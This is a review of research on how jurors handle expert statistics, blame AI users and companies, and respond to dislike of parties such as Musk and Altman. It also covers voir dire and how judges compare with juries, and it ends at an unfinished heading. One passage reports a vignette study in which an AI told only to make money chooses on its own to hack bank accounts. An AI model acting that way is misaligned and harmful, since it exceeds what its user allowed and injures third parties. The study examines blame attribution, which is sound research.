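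Mock jurors had more trouble with the statistics than with the biology. *Statistics in the Jury Box* (Kaye, Hans and colleagues, 2007) used the same mock trial to study two common errors. The FBI's analyst testified that 1 in 5,072 white men would match, which meant about six men in the area. The defence expert counted near matches and arrived at 10 in 5,072, or about 57 men.

A juror commits the "prosecutor's fallacy" by treating the chance that an innocent man would match as the chance that this man is innocent. The opposite error is to dismiss the match altogether because other men would match too. Probability theory gives an answer between the two. If the test always matches the true source, then

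odds after the match = odds before the match ÷ probability of a random match

If the other evidence puts the odds that the hairs are the defendant's at 1 to 100, dividing by the defence expert's figure of 10/5,072 raises them to about 5 to 1, a probability of roughly 84%. A juror who commits the prosecutor's fallacy would put the probability at 99.8%, while one who dismisses the match would leave it at about 1%.

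In the experiment, 40% of jurors agreed that the DNA evidence was entirely worthless because other people could have left the hairs. Kaye and colleagues could only roughly estimate the share who committed the prosecutor's fallacy, at 16%. This is some evidence against the common fear that jurors will give scientific numbers too much weight. However, the defence lawyer in the video had argued that the match was irrelevant, while the prosecutor was scripted not to suggest the opposite fallacy. The difference may therefore reflect what the lawyers said as much as how jurors think.

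Some apparent errors may also have been reasonable doubts. Nearly a third of jurors would not agree that the DNA evidence excluded at least 99% of the population, although both experts' figures implied it. During deliberations, some objected that the FBI's database was too small or might not represent the town, and the FBI's analyst had conceded that it was not a random sample. A juror who rejects a number for that reason has understood the testimony, but the answer would be scored as wrong on a questionnaire.

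The wording of a statistic can also change its effect. Hans reviews research which found that people are more impressed by a match probability of 0.001 than by a chance of 1 in 1,000, although the two are equal.

### Whether opposing experts expose weak science

Courts rely on cross-examination and opposing experts to expose bad science that the judge has let in. These safeguards work properly if they make jurors discount weak evidence without losing trust in strong evidence, which psychologists call sensitivity. Trusting all the experts less, known as skepticism, hurts the side with the better science.

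In a 2008 experiment that Hans describes, Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera had members of the public read a case summary in which the defence expert relied on either good or poor research. Some of them also read testimony from an opposing expert. The readers could tell good research from poor to some extent, but the opposing testimony did not make them better at it. It made them more skeptical of expert testimony in general, even when the defence expert's research was good. A company with strong evidence could therefore be less persuasive just because the other side found an expert willing to disagree.

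An earlier experiment by Kovera and two colleagues, in which undergraduates judged a hostile workplace case, also found that cross-examination did not help them notice flaws in an expert's research. This may be partly because many people don't know what to look for. In national survey data that Hans cites, only 60% of American adults could identify the value of a control group. If jurors don't see why a control group matters, getting an expert to admit that a study lacked one accomplishes little.

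Experiments on forensic evidence are more encouraging. Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett (2021) tested how a defence expert could answer a prosecution witness who claimed a fingerprint match. An expert who said that the print was too poor to judge, or that it excluded the defendant, neutralized the prosecution's evidence. An expert who discussed methods and error rates in general had less effect, perhaps because jurors then had to work out for themselves what the error rates meant for the case. But in a 2024 experiment by Garrett and two other colleagues, testimony about the limits of research on matching bullets to guns did weaken the prosecution's evidence.

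These results don't settle which kind of rebuttal works best. They also measure whether jurors change their minds, not whether they end up right. A confident expert with a bad analysis might undermine a good analysis just as effectively. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, a researcher's overview of the field, concludes that cross-examination and opposing experts help jurors see flaws only some of the time.

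### How people judge doctors who use AI

Most experiments on AI and liability have tested how people divide blame after something goes wrong, and have given participants little or no expert testimony. Medicine was an early subject because doctors may avoid useful software if they expect juries to punish them for trusting it.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2020) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults online. Each read one of four short scenarios in which an AI system recommended either standard or unusual treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice less harshly than doctors who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, doctors got no similar protection from rejecting the advice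 and providing standard care.

So the participants did not treat standard care as a complete defence, and they did not punish doctors simply for following AI advice. Alexander Stremitzer told Relias Media, in *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, that the results run counter to the common view that injury law discourages the use of AI. He added that doctors should still not follow AI advice they strongly believe is wrong.

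Doctors may face more legal risk if they ignore an AI system that turns out to be right. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues gave more than 1,300 people two malpractice cases, in which a radiologist had missed either bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest on a scan (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had caught the problem, and whether participants learned how often the AI made mistakes.

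In the brain bleed case, the radiologist missed the bleed in every version of the scenario. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the scenario did not mention AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. When both had missed it, support for the patient fell from half to a third if participants also learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of its "all clear" results that are wrong.

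That drop makes the judge's rulings on evidence important, because a radiologist's lawyer would want the jury to hear the AI's error rates and a patient's lawyer might try to keep them out. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI is always right until someone tells them otherwise. If so, defendants can partly correct the bias in court by presenting the error rates.

The team's follow-up, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, tested whether a more careful procedure would protect the radiologist. In the case, as described in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the AI flagged a brain bleed, the radiologist missed it, and the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result available. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI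 and then again with it. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of participants faulted the radiologist after a single reading and 53% after a double one. The second reading did not help the patient, but it made the radiologist look more careful, and negligence depends on whether a defendant took reasonable care.

### How people divide blame between users, companies and AI

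Awad and Levine (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, studied crashes in which a person and a machine share control of a car. In each main scenario, either the person or the machine was driving, the other could override the driver, and the car killed a pedestrian. Participants rated the blame and causal responsibility of each from 0 to 100. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When the driver made a mistake and the other failed to step in, participants blamed the human more than the machine.

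In the first two studies, the human scored about 17 points higher than the car or its maker. The gap fell to about 11 points when participants read about the crash in a realistic newspaper article. In a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the gap was 2.6 points.

Awad and Levine argue that juries will be too lenient with carmakers when both the driver and the software fail, so federal rules should set the safety standards. A difference of 2.6 points out of 100 is weak support for that argument. Blame ratings can also differ from verdicts, because a juror could blame the driver more than the company and still make the company pay a large share of the damages.

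How much people blame a user also depends on how much the AI decided for itself. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) recruited British and American participants online and described an AI system that hacked into bank accounts. When the user had told the AI to do this, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 on average and the AI's at 47. When the user had only asked it to make money and the AI chose the hacking itself, the user's rating fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. The ratings changed little further when the AI had also chosen the goal.

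When Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story, participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm and the user as less of a cause, but their view of the AI did not change. In a lawsuit, a company might therefore gain by persuading jurors that its product was a tool following the user's instructions. That would be harder for a company that had advertised the product's ability to act on its own.

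A jury cannot order an AI system to pay damages, because the system is not a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, investigated what happens to the blame that people would have given it. They had 199 American participants each judge two of four cases:

- a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice;
- a harmful weight-loss plan;
- a leaked manuscript;
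- a loss of data.

The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI. The researchers then explained that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

In the first round, 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault. Some of this fault often went to the victim or the user rather than the company, even though an employer is usually liable for an employee's negligence. Nguyen and colleagues found such shifts in 27% to 73% of the cases in which a participant had blamed the AI, depending on how they measured them. That range is too wide to say how common the shifts are, but they could cost victims money.

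Under comparative negligence, a victim's compensation falls in proportion to the victim's share of the fault, so an extra 10 percentage points of fault costs a victim with $100,000 in losses $10,000. A stricter rule, contributory negligence, denies any compensation to a victim who is even slightly at fault. Under this rule, if a juror moves one percentage point of fault from the AI to a victim who previously had none, the victim receives no compensation.

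In a third round, Nguyen and colleagues explained rules of this kind to the participants and gave them a calculator that showed who would pay what. Few participants changed their answers enough to cross a legal threshold, and those who did gave reasons unrelated to the rule or the money. Thresholds may matter more in real trials. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Best and Donohue of states where victims who bear most of the fault get nothing. Juries there were less likely to put a victim's share of the fault above 50% than juries in states without a cutoff, but the two groups of states may differ in other ways.

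Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use AI carelessly, so that the victim could collect all the damages owed from either one. This would help if jurors shifted the AI's fault to a user with no money, but it would not restore the damages a victim loses when jurors shift the fault to the victim.

### From a questionnaire to a verdict

In most of the AI experiments, participants read a short account of what the software had done and how it had caused the harm. In a real lawsuit, those are often the main points in dispute. Carro and Lagnado spelled out each party's contribution so that doubts about the evidence would not affect the answers. That is a sensible way to study blame, but it leaves out the task that critics think jurors cannot do. The DNA experiment tested whether jurors could follow experts, but the testimony was about biology.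 None of these experiments required people to follow rival experts on how a company had trained a language model, or on whether a safer design was possible.

The effects found in vignette experiments could be weaker or stronger in a long trial. A vignette may exaggerate the effect of whatever detail the researchers changed, because participants have little else to consider. In a trial lasting weeks, jurors would weigh the fact that an AI had flagged a scan alongside testimony from the radiologist, the patient's family and several doctors. But that fact could also have more influence if the patient's lawyer raised it with every witness.

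Online volunteers also differ from jurors. They answer alone, often for a small payment (£0.75 in one of Carro and Lagnado's studies), and no real person gains or loses from their decision. Nobody has questioned them about their biases or instructed them at length on the law. Awad and Levine acknowledge that hypothetical cases may not predict reactions to real ones, but they add that earlier research found the biggest discrepancies when people said how they would act themselves, whereas their own study asked people to judge others.

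Even if individual answers were realistic, the percentage of people favoring a side would not equal the percentage of cases that side would win. Suppose courts drew juries of nine at random from people like Bernstein's participants, and the initial majority always decided the verdict. If 56% of individuals favored the patient, as in the version without AI, the patient would win about 64% of the time. If 75% did, roughly the figure when the AI had found the bleed, the patient would win about 95% of the time. The gap between the two versions would grow from 19 points to 31. Deliberation could instead shrink it, for instance if one juror reminded the others that AI systems raise false alarms.

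## Polls and experiments on dislike of companies and executives

Most of the doctors and software makers in those experiments were fictional, so participants had no earlier opinion of them. Jurors in a suit against Tesla or OpenAI usually already have an opinion of the company, often a negative one. Polls have measured this dislike fairly well, but its effect on verdicts is harder to measure because most of the relevant experiments involve criminal defendants, and few involve anyone as famous as Elon Musk.

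### What potential jurors think

AI itself is unpopular. In an NBC News survey in March 2026, it rated better than the Democratic Party, but 52% of respondents viewed the party negatively and only 30% favorably (Fortune, 2026). Slingshot Strategies put open-ended questions to 1,087 American adults between March 23 and April 3, 2026, and recorded their spoken answers. *Americans on AI, in their own words* (Slingshot Strategies, 2026) reports that people use AI and see its potential, but that concern about it is widespread. A juror may therefore use a chatbot every day and still be wary of the company that makes it.

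The polling firm Verasight asked 2,000 American adults how favorable or unfavorable their opinions were of several technology executives, including Musk and Sam Altman. The poll ran on April 21–23, 2026, a few days before jury selection in *Musk v. Altman*. The answers below come from Verasight's *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk* (2026) and *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026).

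| Answer | Musk | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Very favorable | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| Somewhat favorable | 17.3% | 11.4% |
| Neither | 16.2% | 23.9% |
| Somewhat unfavorable | 12.4% | 11.2% |
| Very unfavorable | 34.9% | 16.6% |
| Not familiar with this person | 2.4% | 30.6% |

More people dislike Musk than Altman, but mainly because more people know who Musk is. Among those with a favorable or unfavorable view, 58% were unfavorable to Musk and 61% to Altman. Musk's critics feel more strongly, with about three quarters choosing "very unfavorable", compared with 60% of Altman's.

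If a court drew nine jurors at random from Verasight's respondents, the chance that none had a very unfavorable opinion of Musk would be about 2%. For Altman, it would be about 20%.

Other polls give different figures for Musk. In AP-NORC's national survey from June 2025, *Many hold unfavorable impressions of Musk and Tesla* (2025), 57% had an unfavorable impression of him. A year later, RMG Research polled 1,000 registered voters and found that 48% had an unfavorable opinion of him and 42% a favorable one (Napolitan News Service, 2026). Silver Bulletin's average of many polls, *How popular is Elon Musk?* (2026), put his net favorability at −18.6 points in March 2026, but two recent polls in that average were 21 points apart. Some of the spread may come from the answer choices. Verasight let people say "neither", while RMG offered no neutral choice except "not sure". Federal courts draw jurors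 mainly from voter lists, so RMG's sample of registered voters is in that respect closer to a jury pool.

National figures can still differ from opinion in a particular courthouse's jury pool, because views of both Musk and OpenAI vary by party. AP-NORC found that most Democrats and many independents viewed Musk unfavorably, while Republicans were more positive. The partisan gap is newer for AI companies. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of corporate reputations, OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024. Axios (2026) reported that the difference had reached 12 points by May 2026 and had also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X.

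The jury pool for *Musk v. Altman* came from seven counties around San Francisco Bay, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Case Will Test Jury Process for Rich and Famous* (2026). Those counties are heavily Democratic, so the pool was probably less friendly to both sides than the national polls suggest. Jurors in a conservative part of Texas would probably have been friendlier to both.

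Dislike of Musk also varies by age. In an earlier Pew Research Center survey, 67% of adults under 30 viewed him unfavorably, compared with 49% of those 50 and older. Among Republicans, nearly half of those under 30 disliked him, compared with only 16% of those 50 and older.

Younger people also feel less negative about lawsuits that outside investors finance against large companies. Haselow, Despodova and colleagues (2026) analyzed a survey of 500 people eligible for jury service, 100 from each of five federal court districts that handle many corporate cases, including Northern California. On the researchers' scale, where higher scores meant more negative feelings, baby boomers averaged 2.63 and Generation Z 2.19. The full statistical model, which also included beliefs about patents and corporate reputation, explained about 17% of the variation in these feelings. The survey came from Magna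 Legal Services, a firm that sells jury consulting, and it measured attitudes rather than verdicts.

### Whether publicity changes verdicts

The largest body of research on jurors' prior opinions concerns pretrial publicity, the news and social media coverage that jurors may see before a trial. In a typical experiment, some mock jurors read damaging news stories about a defendant while others read neutral ones, and then they all judge the same trial.

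Nancy Steblay and colleagues combined 44 such tests, with 5,755 participants, in *The Effects of Pretrial Publicity on Juror Verdicts* (1999). The average correlation between seeing negative publicity and judging the defendant guilty was 0.16. If half of all mock jurors convicted, that would mean about 58% of those who saw the negative stories convicted, compared with 42% of the rest. The effect was larger when participants came from real jury pools and when more time passed between the publicity and the verdict.

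*The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, a later dissertation, combined 98 effects and found that negative coverage made defendants seem guiltier and favorable coverage made them seem less guilty. The size of the effect depended on the type of crime, whether the researchers used a real case, and whether they measured individual jurors or whole juries.

*Examining Pretrial Publicity in a Shadow Jury Paradigm* (2014) used a real trial to address the objection that reading a few articles in a laboratory is nothing like living through months of news. The participants included 115 people from the area of the trial, who had seen the coverage in daily life, and 156 whom the researchers exposed to it. Publicity had similar effects on the two groups. People who had seen more of it were more biased, and the bias persisted despite the trial evidence.

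Communications scholar Jon Bruschke thinks the danger of pretrial publicity is "massively overstated", according to Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury's Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity*. Oregon State University reported that he and William Loges compared real trials and found no statistical difference in guilty verdicts between heavily publicized cases and those with almost no coverage. Loges credits the methods courts use to deal with publicity, but the comparison can't rule out other explanations. For example, defendants in famous cases may have better lawyers, which could hide a real effect of the coverage.

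The defendants in these studies faced criminal charges, so the findings may not apply to a civil suit about AI. Crime coverage often includes information that bears directly on guilt, such as a confession or a previous conviction. A juror who dislikes Musk because of his politics has learned nothing about whether OpenAI broke a promise to him, and might find the dislike easier to set aside. On the other hand, the civil standard of proof is much lower than proof beyond a reasonable doubt, so a small bias could decide a close case.

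Discussion among jurors does not reliably remove the bias. A 2020 experiment by Ruva and Coy, described in Palo Alto University's *Bias in the eye of the beholder*, put 495 mock jurors on 96 juries in a criminal case. Some had read publicity against the defendant, some had read publicity against the prosecution, and some had read none. When all the jurors on a jury had read stories against the prosecution, discussion made them more biased. On mixed juries, according to the University of South Florida, jurors who had read those stories persuaded jurors who had seen no publicity to acquit 81% of the time, while jurors who had read stories against the defendant persuaded such jurors to convict 38% of the time.

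Much of that difference may be specific to criminal trials. Criminal juries tend to become more lenient as they deliberate, because a juror who wants to acquit only has to raise a doubt. A civil defendant lacks such a strong presumption in its favor, so dislike of a company might spread more easily than dislike of the accused did here.

### Whether jurors punish companies for being rich

Companies often complain that juries treat them as "deep pockets" and make them pay because they can afford to. Real verdicts give the complaint some support. Haselow and colleagues cite a study of more than 9,000 civil cases in Cook County, Illinois, between 1959 and 1979, in which corporate defendants paid more than individuals, and governments paid more still. The study controlled for the type of case, but the corporations could still have faced stronger claims or different kinds of plaintiff.

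MacCoun (1996), in *Differential Treatment of Corporate Defendants by Juries*, separated the effect of a defendant's wealth from the effect of its being a corporation. He gave each of 256 people from the jury pool in Ventura County, California, six short personal injury cases. The defendant was a poor individual, a wealthy individual, or a corporation with the same assets as the wealthy individual. He combined each verdict and the juror's confidence in it into a score from 1 (certain the defendant was not liable) to 14 (certain the defendant was liable).

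The defendant's wealth made almost no difference to liability ratings, which averaged 8.9 for poor individuals and 9.0 for wealthy ones. Corporations averaged 9.6, and awards against them were also larger. Both effects were small, with correlations of 0.11 for liability and 0.13 for awards. The evidence had a much larger effect. When MacCoun changed the facts so that the defendant was clearly at fault, the average liability rating rose from 7.0 to 11.3, about seven times the difference between a corporation and a wealthy individual.

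In a second experiment, 209 people judged a case about a worker who fell ill after landscaping land that the defendant was developing, either for private use or as a business. Counting a finding of no liability as zero, the average award against a wealthy individual was $85,000 when the land was for his own use and about $124,000 when it was for business, close to the average against a corporation in the business version. Jurors again treated rich and poor individuals alike, and this time liability judgments did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

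MacCoun considered several explanations. Jurors might suspect that people cut corners when trying to make a profit, or find it easier to take money from an organization than from a person. They might also expect more of anyone whose business exposes many people to risk. The last would not necessarily count as a bias, because the law is unclear on whether reasonable care means the same for a company as for an individual.

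Jurors thought the corporation was somewhat richer than the wealthy individual, although MacCoun had described their assets identically. When he adjusted for this in the first experiment, the overall difference in liability was no longer significant, but a difference in awards remained after a similar adjustment in the second. The rich defendants' wealth was also modest by the standards of AI litigation (one owned five snack shops), so jurors who ignored it might not ignore hundreds of billions of dollars.

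Valerie Hans, a coauthor of the DNA experiments, came to a similar view in *Business on Trial* (2000), which draws on polls, mock trials, and interviews with people who had served on juries in business cases. Jurors held companies to a higher standard because they thought companies had more knowledge and more power to prevent harm. But many were at least as suspicious of the person suing. They believed that Americans bring too many frivolous lawsuits, and they looked closely at whether plaintiffs had been careless or were exaggerating their injuries. In an earlier experiment that MacCoun cites, Hans found that nonprofit corporations fared worse than individuals but better than for-profit companies.

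Jurors' suspicion of plaintiffs may help companies more than dislike of business hurts them. In *An Empirical Examination of Civil Voir Dire*, Campbell, Salerno and colleagues (2020) concluded that jurors' biases can harm either side but tend to favor civil defendants. A lawyer for an AI company may therefore do better by questioning the plaintiff's motives for suing than by trying to make jurors like the company.

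### Promises to set feelings aside

When a prospective juror admits to disliking a party, the judge usually asks whether the juror can put the feeling aside and follow the law. *The Inability of Jurors to Self-Diagnose Bias* (Robertson, Yokum and Palmer, 2019) notes that lawyers sometimes call this "the magic question", because the right answer can keep a juror on the panel. Getting a biased juror to that answer is called rehabilitation. Rehabilitation matters a great deal in a trial with a famous party. About 100 people were summoned for *Musk v. Altman*. At the national rate in Verasight's poll, about 35 of them would have viewed Musk very unfavorably. Each side had only four peremptory challenges, so the judge had to decide about the rest largely from what they said about themselves.

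Salerno, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Minimal Versus Extended Voir Dire and Judicial Rehabilitation*, tested both the questions and the remedy in civil cases. They recruited 2,041 online participants for three experiments, each based on a real lawsuit:

- a doctor who missed a torn aorta;
- an insurer that refused to pay a claim in full;
- a genetic testing company that failed to identify a risk of cystic fibrosis.

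Before reading the case, some participants answered a minimal set of voir dire questions about their experience with the law and whether they thought they were biased. Others answered an extended set about their attitudes to lawsuits, the parties and the relevant law, and a third group answered neither set.

JD Supra's *Treat Truncated Voir Dire as Useless* reports that the minimal questions explained only 0.6% of the variation in verdicts and 2% of the variation in damages, while the extended questions explained 20% and 19%. Demographic information did not predict the results, and MacCoun had also found that age, income, education and politics did not predict verdicts. So although young people like Musk and large companies less, a lawyer who removes jurors for being young is probably wasting challenges. It would be better to ask prospective jurors what they think about the kind of conduct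 in dispute.

Half of the design dealt with rehabilitation. Some participants watched a video of a judge asking whether they could set aside any biases and apply the law. They later reported less bias than other participants did, but their attitudes affected their verdicts just as much. Only 11 people answered that they could not be impartial.

Phalen, Bettis and colleagues (2025), in *Jurymen Seldom Rule Against a Person That They Like*, used the same participants to study how feelings about a defendant might affect a verdict. After the verdict, participants rated their resentment, disgust and moral outrage toward the defendant. They also rated evidence that had nothing to do with the defendant's behavior, such as whether the doctors would have found the torn aorta if the patient had not refused tests. People who felt angrier at the defendant were more likely to accept the plaintiff's side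 on these points. Each one-unit rise in the emotion score was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of a vote for liability and, among those who found liability, with awards about 14% higher.

This could explain why promises of impartiality fail. If dislike changes how believable the evidence seems, a juror can weigh all of it conscientiously and still reach a slanted verdict, without noticing any bias to set aside. The judge's question made no difference to the pattern. But Phalen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test causation, and finding a doctor liable may have made people angrier. Their anger also came mostly from the case itself, so the study did not measure the effect of a dislike formed years earlier over something unrelated.

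Earlier work on rehabilitation mostly used criminal cases. In *The Effects of Rehabilitative Voir Dire on Juror Bias and Decision Making* (2010), Caroline Crocker and Margaret Bull Kovera showed mock jurors a trial with an insanity defense after a judge had questioned them in either the standard way or a rehabilitative one. Rehabilitation made participants more favorable to the defense, but it moved biased and unbiased jurors about equally, so it did not bring the biased ones into line with the rest. Christine Ruva's review chapter, *Pretrial Publicity's Effects on Jurors' and Judges' Decisions* (2024), also concludes that judges' efforts to rehabilitate jurors typically fail, although many judges believe in them.

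A live exchange in court might work better than a recorded question. Salerno and colleagues put the same question to everyone in the rehabilitation group, whether or not they had admitted a bias, whereas a real judge can follow up, watch the juror's reaction and excuse anyone who hesitates. Even so, the experiments give courts little reason to treat a juror's promise to be fair as proof of impartiality. The promise mostly shows that the juror wants to be fair or to appear fair. What the juror said before the judge asked for it, especially about the issues in the case, is better evidence.

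A juror who dislikes Musk will not necessarily vote against him. The extended questions left about 80% of the variation in verdicts unexplained, and the average effects of publicity and corporate status are small. Dislike is most likely to affect a verdict when the evidence is closely balanced.

### When jurors dislike both sides

Most research on juror bias involves one unpopular party, usually the defendant. In *Musk v. Altman*, both sides had reason to worry about bias. Judge Gonzalez Rogers said before the trial that jurors might like or dislike them all equally, and that she did not know whether this "cuts one way or the other". Adam Shlahet, a law professor at Fordham, told Bloomberg Government that the groups with strong feelings about Musk and about Altman probably overlap quite a lot.

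Dislike of Musk and dislike of Altman would cancel out only if the same jurors disliked both men about equally, and Verasight's poll suggests that many Americans don't. Nearly a third had never heard of Altman, so any dislike they brought to court would count only against Musk. That share is probably lower in the Bay Area, where OpenAI is based.

Even if jurors distrusted both men equally, that distrust would hurt the side with the burden of proof. If a juror believes neither man and the documents favor neither side, the plaintiff loses, except on a defense that the defendant must prove. The side with the burden therefore needs emails and contracts that jurors can believe without trusting the person who wrote them.

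The closest experiment, published by Ruva and Guenther in 2017, had 648 participants. Some of its juries mixed people who had read publicity against different sides of a criminal case. According to Palo Alto University, these mixed juries could reach less biased decisions than juries whose members had all read the same slant. But arguing with people of the opposite bias did little to correct individual jurors' interpretations of the evidence or their memory errors. A jury split between Musk's critics and Altman's might work the same way. A jury whose members all dislike both men differs because nobody on it has a reason to defend either one. Its members might ignore the personalities and concentrate on the documents, or they might decide which man is worse and interpret the evidence to fit.

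Jury consultants expect a party's story to matter more than its personality. Laurie Kuslansky thought Musk had a slight advantage because his account, that OpenAI was always supposed to remain a nonprofit, was simple and appealing, even if he was not appealing himself. Ellen Leggett said that jurors focus on personalities at the start of a trial and shift to the facts as these become engrossing. MacCoun's first experiment fits this view, since clearer evidence of fault influenced jurors much more than the type of defendant did. But his jurors read about slip-and-fall accidents involving people they had never heard of.

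## Studies of judges and juries in real courts

Real trials have stakes that mock trials lack, but researchers rarely know which side deserved to win. Most studies of real trials therefore compare juries with judges. They either ask the judge who heard a case how it should have come out, or compare the results of jury trials with those of bench trials.

### Asking the judge for a second verdict

In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, of the University of Chicago, asked trial judges around the country to report what the juries in their trials had decided and what they themselves would have decided alone. The results appeared in *The American Jury* (1966). *The "Kettleful of Law" in Real Jury Deliberations* (Diamond, Murphy and Rose, 2012) reports that in about 4,000 civil trials, judge and jury agreed on who should win 78% of the time.

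In criminal trials, juries that disagreed with the judge were nearly always more lenient. Juries that disagreed with the judge in civil trials did not lean toward either side, according to *Jury Research in America*, a review of the early research. *Decisionmaking About General Damages* reports that juries in personal injury cases were no more likely than judges to favor the plaintiff, but that when they found a defendant liable, they awarded about 20% more on average than the judge would have.

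Agreement is not the same as accuracy, since a judge and a jury can make the same mistake. Suppose that each is right with probability *p* and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement rate = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If the judge and jury are equally accurate and their errors are independent, an agreement rate of 78% means that each is right about 87% of the time. But their errors are probably no more independent than those of fellow jurors, so the true figure could be lower. Jurors may also pick up the judge's opinion from his or her manner during the trial, which would raise agreement without making anyone more accurate.

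Critics of juries worry most about hard cases. Later writers often report that Kalven and Zeisel found judges and juries agreed as often in difficult cases as in easy ones. That finding seems to come from the criminal trials, and the judges had rated almost all of those easy to understand. *Jury Research in America* notes that comparable civil figures were not available.

In 1994, the psychologists Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod tested whether judges and juries disagree more in complex trials, using 160 civil and criminal trials in 33 states. They separated complexity into difficult evidence, difficult law, and quantity of information, and found that none of the three was significantly related to whether judge and jury agreed. However, they could compare verdicts in only 67 civil trials, and the agreement rate in those was 63%, well below Kalven and Zeisel's figure. If half of those trials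 had been complex and half simple, the agreement rates would have had to differ by about 23 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. So the study is good evidence that agreement does not collapse in complex cases, but it could easily have missed a moderate decline.

In a 1987 Louis Harris survey, state and federal trial judges expressed less confidence in civil juries when cases were complex. Most still rejected a proposal to limit the use of juries in highly technical or complicated business cases, according to *How Judges View Civil Juries*.

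### Patent trials before judges and juries

Patent suits test technical ability better than the average civil trial does. Moore's *Judges, Juries, and Patent Cases* (2000) covers every American patent case that went to trial from 1983 to 1999. Juries decided 533 of them and judges 676.

| Outcome | Juries | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Patent owner won the case | 68% | 51% |
| Patent was valid | 71% | 64% |
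| Patent was enforceable | 75% | 72% |
| Defendant infringed the patent | 71% | 59% |
| Infringement was willful | 71% | 53% |
| Appeals court upheld the decision on an issue | 78% | 78% |

Moore thought the last row, which defenders of juries like to cite, proved little. After a bench trial, the appeals court can check the judge's written findings. A jury usually gives no reasons for its answers, so the appeals court presumes that the jurors found every disputed fact in the winner's favor. It then asks only whether the evidence could support those findings, which can be true even when the jurors were confused.

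Moore also found that when the same patent raised questions of both validity and infringement, juries decided both for the same side 86% of the time, compared with 74% for judges. This is worrying because the two questions often favor opposite sides. A broad patent is more likely to be infringed, but it is also more likely to cover something that already existed, which would make it invalid. Juries were also more likely than judges to decide entirely for one side when a case involved several patents or products. Moore suspected that some jurors were choosing a party and then filling in the answers to match.

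Jury verdicts also varied with who had sued. A company accused of infringement can sue first and ask the court to declare that it has done nothing wrong. Patent owners won 38% of jury trials that began this way, compared with 68% when they had brought the suit themselves. In trials before judges, the win rate was almost the same whoever had sued. Jurors may sympathize with whichever side appears to be the injured party. Alternatively, accused companies may sue first when they have strong cases and can pick a favorable court, but then judges should have ruled for them more often too.

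Trial judges correct some of this. After a finding of willful infringement, a judge may raise the damages to up to three times the original amount. Judges did so in 95% of cases where they had found willfulness themselves, but in only 63% of cases where a jury had.

### Why win rates mislead

Only 6.9% of the patent suits that ended in those years reached trial, and the parties had largely chosen which ones, so the gap of 17 percentage points may not reflect how much juries favor patent owners.

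Suppose a patent owner is suing for $10 million and a trial would cost each side $1 million. If both sides think the owner has a 60% chance of winning, the owner expects to end up with $5 million after costs and the defendant expects to lose $7 million. Any settlement between those figures leaves both better off than a trial. Now suppose the owner puts the chance at 70% and the defendant puts it at 40%. The owner won't take less than $6 million and the defendant won't pay more than $5 million, so they go to trial.

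Such disagreements are most likely when a case is close. The economists George Priest and Benjamin Klein therefore predicted in 1984 that plaintiffs would win about half of all trials, whatever the law or the prejudices of the people deciding. If everyone knows that juries lean toward patent owners, defendants will pay more to settle and the cases that reach trial will still be close, so juries could be strongly biased even if plaintiffs win half the time.

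By the same reasoning, Moore should have found similar win rates before judges and juries. The gap may have arisen because lawyers misjudged juries, which were fairly new to patent law. Juries heard less than 3% of patent trials in the late 1960s, compared with 59% between 1997 and 1999. Moore expected the win rate before juries to move toward 50% as lawyers gained experience. But *Rush to Judgment*, a later study of eleven years of patent trials, also found juries more favorable to patent owners, so inexperience is now a less convincing explanation. That study also found, to the researchers' surprise, that the length of the trial had no effect on who won.

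Judges and juries may also hear different kinds of cases. A claim that carries a jury right goes to a judge only if neither side asks for a jury. A patent owner who seeks only a court order against future infringement has no right to a jury. Moore's model adjusted for the year and for who had sued, but not for the strength of the evidence or the kind of technology.

Outside patent law, by contrast, plaintiffs have won more often before judges than before juries. In 2005 they won 53.2% of civil jury trials and 65.7% of civil bench trials, according to Justice Department figures in the Center for Justice & Democracy's *Snapshot of Justice* (2010). In medical malpractice, they won 22.7% before juries and 50% before judges. These figures are a poor reason for an injured patient to avoid juries, because patients who agree to a bench trial may have unusually strong cases.

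The same caution applies to patent cases. *Populism and Patents* (Moore, 2007) reported that individuals won 74% of patent jury trials against corporations. This might reflect the small bias against companies that MacCoun measured. But inventors with weak cases may not find a lawyer willing to take on a large company, so that only stronger cases get to trial. A fairer comparison would have a judge and a jury decide similar claims by the same plaintiff, which is roughly what happened when Epic Games sued Apple and Google over their app stores.

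### What cameras recorded in Arizona

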